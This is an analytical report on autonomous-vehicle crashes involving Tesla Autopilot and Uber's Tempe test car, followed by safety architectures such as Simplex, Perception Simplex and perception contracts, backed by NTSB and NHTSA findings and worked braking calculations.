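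Both sides therefore accepted that Huang should have been watching, but they disagreed about whether Tesla also had to design for drivers who don't. The NTSB has the better argument, because a manufacturer that makes human attention its main safeguard needs some evidence that drivers will stay attentive. Tesla also had information from its whole fleet and could change the software in every car, whereas Huang could only avoid the spot or watch more closely.

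Tesla also argued that Autopilot makes driving safer overall, and in a December 2019 letter to Senator Edward Markey it provided data indicating that customers who use Autopilot are much less likely to crash. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) later found that Tesla's cars largely report crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, while only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Tesla's figures therefore leave out many crashes, although this alone does not show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

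### Crossing trailers at Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a trailer near Williston, Florida. The truck was turning left across the highway and had failed to give way. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. According to Sumwalt, the car detected torque on the wheel for only 2 percent of the time Autopilot was active.

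This crash provides unusually direct evidence that the camera system's data did not cover the situation the car encountered. The system recognised vehicles using a large dataset of images of their rear ends, and NHTSA stated that the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in that dataset. The radar was also designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) needed both sensors to agree.

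Images of crossing vehicles were missing because the industry had decided to concentrate on rear-end collisions, not because anyone had overlooked them. The 2011 research project had included crossing vehicles, but when NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, none of those that replied had designed AEB to brake for them. In NHTSA's own track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing dummy vehicle. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, because the system had performed as designed.

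On 1 March 2019, almost three years after Williston, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit the side of a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. This car also went under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver, Jeremy Banner, died. The NTSB's brief, available as AI Incident Database's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the inattention of Banner, who would otherwise have seen the truck in time.

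IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* reports that Tesla told investigators the car's warning and braking functions were not designed for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. By then, more data could have addressed part of the problem, since trailers are common and easy to photograph from the side. Tesla had also introduced driveable-space braking the year before. According to the NTSB's slides, however, the space under the trailer looked large enough for the car to pass through. If the Model 3 had the new function, it may have classified that gap as open road. Such a safeguard does not need to recognise a trailer, but it must measure the height of the gap beneath it.

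Driver monitoring had almost no time to work. Banner switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash, and the car detected no torque on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Tesla said this was too short to trigger a warning. In a statement quoted by Transport Topics' *NTSB*, it also said that drivers who use Autopilot properly and are ready to take control are safer than those without it. That may be true, but it doesn't address the NTSB's objection that the system let drivers use it improperly.

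Blocking Autopilot outside its operational design domain (ODD) could have stopped both drivers from using it on these roads. Autopilot was intended for highways without cross traffic, so both roads were outside its ODD. The five-mile stretch at Delray Beach has about 34 intersections and private driveways, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020), or one every 240 metres on average. Sumwalt told the Senate that Level 2 systems can already determine what type of road a car is on. A car could therefore block Autopilot on such roads even if its cameras could not recognise a trailer.

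After Williston, the NTSB had asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot in this way and had asked NHTSA to check that manufacturers did so. In its reply to the Mountain View report, NHTSA (2020) called such a check complex and potentially impractical, because an ODD also includes weather, lighting, speed and traffic. This objection is reasonable for a single test of every condition, but much less so for a check of road type alone. NHTSA also said it saw no need for a defect investigation of Autopilot at that time.

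### Recall and court cases

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after eleven crashes at scenes with stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and these frontal crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds.

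The drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's requirements for showing engagement. This supports the NTSB's criticism of torque monitoring, although a collection of crashes cannot show how often drivers caught Autopilot's errors in time. One of the crashes repeated the pattern from Florida when a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. NHTSA again concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

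In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. A software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not block Autosteer on roads with cross traffic. According to the recall papers that NHTSA published, Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but said it was acting to resolve the investigation.

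Four months later, NHTSA questioned whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By January 2026, almost 99 percent of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not measure whether their drivers pay more attention.

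Courts have also begun to divide responsibility between Tesla and its drivers. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent at fault for a crash in April 2019. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had bent down to pick up his phone when the car ran through a junction and killed a 22-year-old woman beside a parked vehicle. The jury awarded about 243 million dollars, including 200 million in punitive damages. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce those damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

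Another case arose from a crash in February 2023, five years after the one in Culver City. A Model S on Autopilot was travelling at about 70 mph when it hit a fire truck parked across lanes of a California motorway, killing the car's driver. The judge let the family's misrepresentation claims proceed and called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the company's marketing had led the driver to trust the system too much.

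## The Tempe crash of March 2018: emergency braking switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system (ADS). The ADS did all the driving on mapped test routes, while an employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

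The Tesla at Culver City detected the fire truck half a second before impact, whereas Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor faults. Having several kinds of sensor helped, because radar and lidar had already been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds when she became visible in the forward camera's recording, about two seconds before impact. The car still hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed from 44 mph only because its route turned right at the next junction.

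### Five seconds of changing labels

Uber's software labelled every object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It changed Herzberg's label repeatedly but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 seconds | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
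| 4.2 seconds | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 seconds | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 seconds | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 seconds | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 seconds | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

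The software used the label to predict where an object would go. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of traveling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but could still predict a crossing from the person's movement if the label "pedestrian" stayed the same.

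The prediction also depended on the object's tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using that history and treated the object as new. One position is not enough to calculate a speed, so the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label then lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along the left lane, and neither prediction put the object in the car's path.

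Herzberg was walking steadily into the car's lane. She crossed the adjacent lane, which is 4.1 metres wide, in about 2.4 seconds, a pace of roughly 1.7 metres per second. Two position measurements taken a second apart would have shown this movement clearly, however the software labelled her. But in the tenth of a second after the software first labelled her a bicycle, she moved only about 17 centimetres, presumably too little to outweigh its assumption that bicycles follow their lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

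When the first details came out, Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist in Bielefeld, pointed out in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019) that a system that keeps discarding trajectories can't apply the simple rule that anything moving into the car's path is a danger, whatever it is. He thinks a decent hazard analysis would have found the flaw.

The changing labels were a sign that something was wrong. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that the car had no robust strategy for resolving uncertain perception, and that slowing down would probably have been safe because no other cars were on the road. If the car had started braking at a gentle 2 m/s² when the label began to alternate, it would have reached the crossing point about a second later than it did. By then Herzberg would have been almost two metres farther on and out of its way. However, a car that slows at every change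 of label may slow very often.

Keeping the tracking history would not solve every problem of this kind. In a later crash, a Nissan hit a pedestrian, who ended up in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the taxi's software lost track of the pedestrian during the first collision and never again tracked them for long. Braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane would have been just enough to avoid the second collision.

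### One second without braking

Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its emergency rules prevented it from braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so at the 5 m/s³ limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

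In an emergency, the software began "action suppression". It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator during that second. If the danger remained, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

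Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. This was a reasonable concern. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not attribute these to needless braking. The board accepted that a short delay can make technical sense in a prototype, but it objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake for a collision that was already unavoidable.

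The logged speeds give an estimate of what braking could have achieved. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance required 19.3² ÷ (2 × 22.3), or about 8.4 m/s², which was more than Uber allowed. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s

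or about 17 mph. This assumes that the brakes reach 7 m/s² instantly, which the jerk limit did not permit. If deceleration instead builds up from zero by 5 m/s² every second, the car loses 2.5t² of its speed in t seconds. It would have reached Herzberg after 1.23 seconds, when it had lost only 3.8 m/s, and hit her at about 35 mph.

| Braking | Speed at impact | Energy compared with the actual crash |
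|---|---|---|
| As in the crash | 39 mph | 100% |
| 7 m/s² at once, but only after the one-second delay | 37 mph | 91% |
| From 1.2 seconds, with the 5 m/s³ jerk limit | 35 mph | 79% |
| From 1.2 seconds, with a 20 m/s³ jerk limit | 23 mph | 36% |
| From 1.2 seconds, 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph | 20% |
| From 1.2 seconds, 9 m/s² at once | None (stops about 1.6 metres short) | 0% |

The last row uses the deceleration that police found the car could reach on this road. All the rows leave out the time that real brakes need to respond. The 35 mph figure also leaves out the car's gentle slowing for its turn. If the braking had built on that slowing, the impact speed would have been about 30 mph.

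Changing only one of Uber's rules would have made little difference. Without the delay, the operator would have been alerted a second earlier, but the car would still not have braked hard, because it could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's limits. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed braking to lessen an impact, the car would have braked for only the last fifth of a second. Even with both rules changed, the car would have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph unless Uber had also raised the jerk limit.

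Braking also gives a pedestrian more time to move clear. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (0.64 metres) to clear the car (Macrae, 2022, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*). Instant braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by about 0.44 seconds. At her pace, she would have walked 0.75 metres in that time, so the car might just have missed her.

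A correct prediction of her path would have made such hard braking unnecessary. When the software settled on "bicycle" 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from her. Even with the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, it could have stopped in about 42 metres.

### Volvo's disabled warning and braking systems

The XC90 came with City Safety, Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It used its own radar and camera, so the changing labels in Uber's software would not have affected it. But City Safety switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

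Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons for switching off City Safety. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to decide which command to follow if City Safety and Uber's system both tried to brake. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (May 2018) had earlier reported another explanation from Uber, that it disabled emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

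Ladkin defends the general idea of switching off one of two overlapping safety systems. If both run, engineers have to analyse every way they might interact, which can be an enormous task. But he thinks using different radar frequencies would have been better in this case. Uber did that after the crash and resumed testing nine months later with City Safety switched on, which suggests that the conflict could have been solved before the crash.

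Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle to estimate what City Safety would have done. It would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 runs, the car slowed enough without the operator's help for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The warning alone might have helped. If the operator had reacted to it in 1.5 seconds and then braked with full force, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 13 mph.

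These simulations probably overstate how well City Safety would have performed. Volvo ran them itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The results also fit poorly with the system's stated limits. It could respond to pedestrians when the car was travelling at up to 43 mph, and it could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The car would have been going slightly over 43 mph when braking began, so a 28 mph reduction would have left an impact speed of about 15 mph in the three collisions, rather than the simulated speeds of under 10 mph.

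Physical tests support the NTSB's conclusion that Volvo's emergency braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In Euro NCAP's tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. David Zuby, then chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Claims Journal (2018) that Herzberg might have survived if Volvo's system had been able to intervene.

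### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. An internal audit recommended an independent system that would brake automatically when a common type of collision was imminent, according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph, Uber had made these changes:

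- City Safety's warning and braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber's radars used a different frequency, and the two companies had agreed which system takes priority when both command the brakes.
- The software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed.
- It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when it could only lessen an impact. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.
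- Two employees rode in every car. A camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, and it also notified a supervisor.
- A new safety department, separate from the development and testing teams, took over operational safety and training.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version labelled Herzberg correctly from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber said the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

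This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Uber's engineers developed the new software knowing the details of the crash. The new version also contained other changes, so it is unclear which one was decisive. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe.

### Whether the data lacked this case

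*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the crash as an AI system meeting "unexpected inputs". The changing labels partly support this reading. Ryan et al. (2024) explain in *What's my role?* that learned components detected and classified the objects. A person walking beside a bicycle combines two familiar shapes, and a classifier trained mostly on pedestrians without bicycles and on people riding them could easily switch between labels. But the NTSB's reports do not describe Uber's training data, so they do not show how many such scenes it contained.

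The situation was very common. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 percent happen between intersections. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used moving dummies to train its operators for this. At the crash site, brick paving on the median looked like a footpath, and the city had put up four signs to tell people not to cross there.

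Uber therefore knew about this hazard but had not designed its software to anticipate it. The NTSB's explanation is not entirely consistent. In one passage, it writes that the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere, it writes that the software could recognise pedestrians anywhere but did not account for them crossing between crosswalks. The second account is more plausible, because the missing assumption was about where people go rather than what they look like.

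Better training data could have prevented the crash if it had produced a stable "pedestrian" label early enough. But classifiers will always make some mistakes, and Uber's design turned an ordinary mistake into a failure to predict a collision. If the software had kept its tracking history, it could have worked out that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" was moving sideways into the car's lane. Ryan et al. note that learned components also helped to predict paths, but discarding the history was a design decision. The main technical failure therefore appears to have been the design assumptions, though a gap in the training data may have contributed.

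### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put it. She looked down there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last long glance began about six seconds before impact and ended one second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

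The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture led to poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a failure to guard against complacency, all of which contributed to the crash. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The human factors website Visual Expert calls it very surprising that the board named the operator first among the causes, since it had accepted that people are poor at monitoring automation.

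This criticism is largely right. The operator broke a clear rule, and watching the road would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But Uber had made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency and then weakened the measures that supported her. In autumn 2017 it had switched to one operator per car, which let it put more test cars on the road. The remaining operator also had to log unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras inside the cars, although such checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. When the software recognised the emergency, it waited a second before alerting the operator, which left her a fifth of a second to act.

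No one at Uber's self-driving division worked solely on assessing the risks of road testing. The division had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety department and no formal safety plan. Macrae adds that Uber could put new software on public roads without it passing a defined set of track tests, and that staff could not halt testing if they had a safety concern. These gaps help explain how the design rules, the disabled Volvo system and the change to a single operator could all be in place at once. Each decision had a practical justification, but each increased Uber's reliance on an operator it hardly supervised.

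According to Ryan et al., in 2019 prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court. But *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* states that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator, which is hard to reconcile with the settlement.

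## Perception Simplex: a non-learned obstacle detector behind a neural network

Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe, could have checked for obstacles independently of Uber's software. Researchers at the University of Illinois developed Perception Simplex, a more systematic version of the same idea. Neural networks handle normal driving, and a simple geometric program checks the lidar data for obstacles they missed. The program contains no learned components, so its developers can prove which obstacles it must detect and at what distance.

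### Sha's Simplex architecture

The name comes from an architecture for control systems that Lui Sha, also at Illinois, described in a 2001 article. It has a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a switch that selects between them. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

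Sha's argument for simplicity starts from the fact that every development budget is finite. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's article of the same name, gives the model behind this argument. A program of complexity C, developed with effort E, works correctly with probability e^(−C/E), which is 90 percent when C = 1 and E = 10. If three teams each write their own version with a third of the effort and the system follows the majority, the probability falls to 83 percent, even if the versions fail independently. If half the effort instead goes to the complex program and half to a backup a tenth as complex, the chance that at least one works rises to 99.6 percent, though the system also needs a switch that always picks a working version.

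Sometimes a switch can check the complex program's output directly. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a fast but unverified sorting program. A checker can quickly confirm that the list is in order, and a slow, verified program takes over if it is not. Steering and braking commands often have no such test, so the switch checks whether the simple controller could still handle the situation after the command is carried out. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a second controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

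*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car driving towards a wall at 15 m/s from one metre away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because it cannot stop in time. The system has to switch to the simple controller while the car is still in a recoverable state.

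Suppose a car travels at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d, and the simple controller brakes at a after a delay δ. The complex controller proposes an acceleration u for the next T seconds. This would change the speed to v′ = v + uT and the distance to d′ = d − vT − uT²/2. The switch accepts the proposal only if

d′ ≥ v′δ + v′²/2a

For a car at 15 m/s with a = 6 m/s², a brake delay of 0.2 seconds and a check every 0.1 seconds, the switch rejects an acceleration of 2 m/s² once the obstacle is closer than 23.8 metres. It still lets the car hold its speed until the obstacle is 23.3 metres away, and then the simple controller brakes.

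Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes a minimum time under the simple controller so that the system settles before the switch. The recoverable states can be hard to calculate for a real vehicle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing the switching conditions in advance, which saves time on the road, and checking each command as it comes, which allows more freedom but may be too slow for a small onboard computer.

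### Where the distance comes from

The switching condition contains d, the distance to the obstacle. If d comes from a neural network that has missed a stopped truck, the condition holds for every command, so the switch never activates the brake controller, even though that controller has been proved correct.

Earlier versions of Simplex for cars did not solve this problem. The version in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates every position the car could reach and switches if any of them overlaps an obstacle, so it needs the obstacles' positions as input. Rules on safe distances, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, need the same information.

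Perception Simplex therefore adds a second source for d. It limits the detection task to what braking requires. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know which parts of the road are occupied, but not by what. It can tolerate underestimating the distance to an obstacle, which only makes it brake early, but overestimates are dangerous and need a strict limit. A detector built on these requirements doesn't label objects, so label changes like those in Tempe could not have affected it.

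### Detecting obstacles by geometry

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses an existing lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so in each direction it records a column of points, starting with the nearest point on the road. The algorithm moves up the column and calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is about zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on an upright surface. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm classifies that point and all those above it as an obstacle.

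The lidar's dimensions determine where each beam goes. A beam that points down at an angle ξ from a lidar at height H is at height H − D tan ξ when it reaches distance D. The researchers proved that the algorithm detects an upright obstacle on flat ground exactly when one of two conditions holds:

- At least two beams from the same column hit the obstacle.
- One beam hits it, and the line from the last road point to that hit is steeper than 10 degrees.

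For example, three neighbouring beams from a lidar two metres above the road might reach the ground at 28, 31 and 35 metres. If a box stands 30 metres away, the first beam hits the road in front of it. The second hits the box 6 centimetres above the ground, and the third hits it at 29 centimetres if the box is tall enough.

| Box | Beams that hit it | Slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm high, 30 m away | One, at 6 cm | 2° from the last road point | Treated as road |
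| 30 cm high, 30 m away | Two, at 6 and 29 cm | 90° between the two hits | Detected |
| 20 cm high, 28.3 m away | One, at 17 cm | 30° from the last road point | Detected |

A small box can therefore appear and disappear as the car approaches. To get a simple bound, Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line above all the worst cases. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar. For the 64-laser roof lidar in Waymo's public dataset, their exact calculation gives a minimum height for guaranteed detection of less than half a metre throughout its 75-metre range. They extended the proof to slanted surfaces, obstacles raised off the ground, changes in the road's gradient and small errors in measured distance.

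The guarantee also requires the obstacle to be too wide to fit between neighbouring beam positions, which for this lidar means about 18 centimetres wide at a distance of 75 metres. The obstacle must reflect enough laser light, and at least one beam must hit the road in front of it. The nearest beam reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so detecting closer objects requires additional lidars lower on the car.

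The researchers also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather recordings, chosen at random from 202 in Waymo's dataset. They counted an obstacle as detected if the algorithm covered at least 75 percent of its width and did not overestimate its distance by more than 10 centimetres plus 5 percent.

| Obstacles, counted in every frame | Number |
|---|---|
| All labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
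| Far enough away for the roof lidar | 93,030 |
| Posing a risk of collision | 7,565 |
| Detected according to the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Possible misses | 163 |

The researchers then examined the 163 possible misses by hand. They judged that the human-drawn label was too large or in the wrong place in 153 cases, and that the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes in the other 10, which left no misses. However, they made these judgements themselves and inspected only the cases that counted against the algorithm. Many of the 7,565 entries are also the same obstacle in successive frames. Counting recordings instead, one could conclude only that the algorithm misses something in fewer than 17 percent of them.

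This matters less than it would for a neural network, because the main evidence is the proof. But the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering then groups the points into objects and filters out noise, and the evidence for those steps is the 16 recordings.

### The braking response

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, placed this detector in a "safety layer" behind Apollo 5.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The safety layer repeats the following steps whenever either detector produces new output:

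1. It checks whether Apollo's own output covers each obstacle that the lidar algorithm has found.
2. If it does, the safety layer leaves the response to Apollo.
3. If it does not, the safety layer calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car could stop, given how fast the obstacle can accelerate.
4. If they could, it applies the emergency brake.

The safety layer only compares two lists of obstacles, so unlike the detectors of unfamiliar input described earlier, it does not have to determine whether a scene resembles the training data.

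Braking helps only if the car is slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If that distance, minus a small margin, is D, and the software takes at most L seconds to respond, the car needs D = vL + v²/2a. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a response time of 0.01 seconds, the researchers calculated a limit of 17.7 m/s (40 mph) for their simulated lidar, which implies that the lidar reliably detects the back of a car at about 21 metres. For the other rows of the table, they applied the same formula to their estimates of lidar's range in haze and fog, and to Waymo's lidar.

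| Lidar and weather | Reliable range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated 32-laser lidar, clear air | 21 m | 17.7 m/s (40 mph) |
| The same lidar in haze | 10 m | 12.1 m/s (27 mph) |
| The same lidar in dense fog | 1 m | 3.6 m/s (8 mph) |
| Waymo's 64-laser lidar, clear air | 75 m | 33.4 m/s (75 mph) |

The assumed response time is optimistic. The two parts of the safety layer together took up to 48 milliseconds in the researchers' measurements, and real brakes also need time to respond. Adding 0.2 seconds for the brakes would lower the first limit to about 16 m/s.

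### Results in simulation

In the simulation, a car drove towards a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 metres away, at eight speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. The researchers ran every combination ten times in each of three setups, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first setup, Apollo drove without the safety layer. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, as a best case. In the third, the researchers removed the obstacle from Apollo's output, so that only the safety layer could prevent a collision.

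Below 17.7 m/s, the third setup had the same outcomes as the best case. Some collisions are unavoidable even below this speed, since a car at 15 m/s cannot stop within 10 metres. Above 17.7 m/s, the third setup had more collisions than the best case because the safety layer sometimes detected the obstacle too late. It still stopped the car in time in some of these runs, partly because false alarms happened to make it brake early.

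These results confirm that the software behaves as the formula predicts, but they cover few conditions. Only three of the eight speeds were below the limit, and every run used a parked car, which is one of the easiest objects for a lidar to detect because it is tall, wide and reflective. The proof is more informative than the simulation about low or narrow objects.

The system would have suited the Culver City crash well, because detection at 21 metres would have been early enough. The Tesla reached 31 mph, and a car braking at 7.5 m/s² stops from that speed in about 13 metres. In the Mountain View crash, the car would have needed about 67 metres to stop from 71 mph. A lidar like Waymo's could have detected an obstacle at that distance, but the simulated one could not. Neither Tesla had a lidar. Tesla's later driveable-space braking follows a similar principle but uses cameras.

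Bansal and colleagues include the Tempe crash in their survey of crashes that motivated the design, but it fits the design poorly. Uber's software had detected Herzberg but predicted her path wrongly. A safety layer that acts only on missed obstacles would have left the response to Uber's software, as long as that software's output included her position. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and she was walking into the car's path.

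### Perception contracts

Another group at Illinois, led by Sayan Mitra, keeps the neural network as the source of d and tries to measure how wrong it can be. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph. The driver can avoid speeding by staying 5 mph below the limit. If a network's distance estimate is never more than 2 metres too long, the car in the earlier example is safe if the switch acts at a reported distance of 25.8 metres instead of 23.8.

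Mitra's group calls such a limit a perception contract. For each true state x of the car and its surroundings, the contract M gives a set M(x) of outputs that the network may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every permitted environment, such as any weather on a given list, the network's output lies within M(x).
- **Correctness:** whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its response keeps the car in a safe state.

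Engineers can prove correctness mathematically because it depends only on the car's motion and the controller. Conformance concerns the network, and they check it on recorded or simulated data. The proof therefore assumes that the error stays within a range derived from finite data. Mitra describes the result as a statistical guarantee. His group has applied the method to lane keeping and, in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), to automatic landing with a camera.

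In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use contracts while the car is driving. Their software takes the network's output, works out the range of true states that could have produced it, and steers and brakes for the most dangerous of them. They learned this range from about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, collected in three hours of simulated driving on three roads and in 20 kinds of weather. A small neural network outputs the range, so this safeguard is itself a learned component.

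The correction was tested on a simulated car following another vehicle, in 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two standard networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, it left its lane or hit the other vehicle in all 45 combinations with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8 percent on average.

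| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
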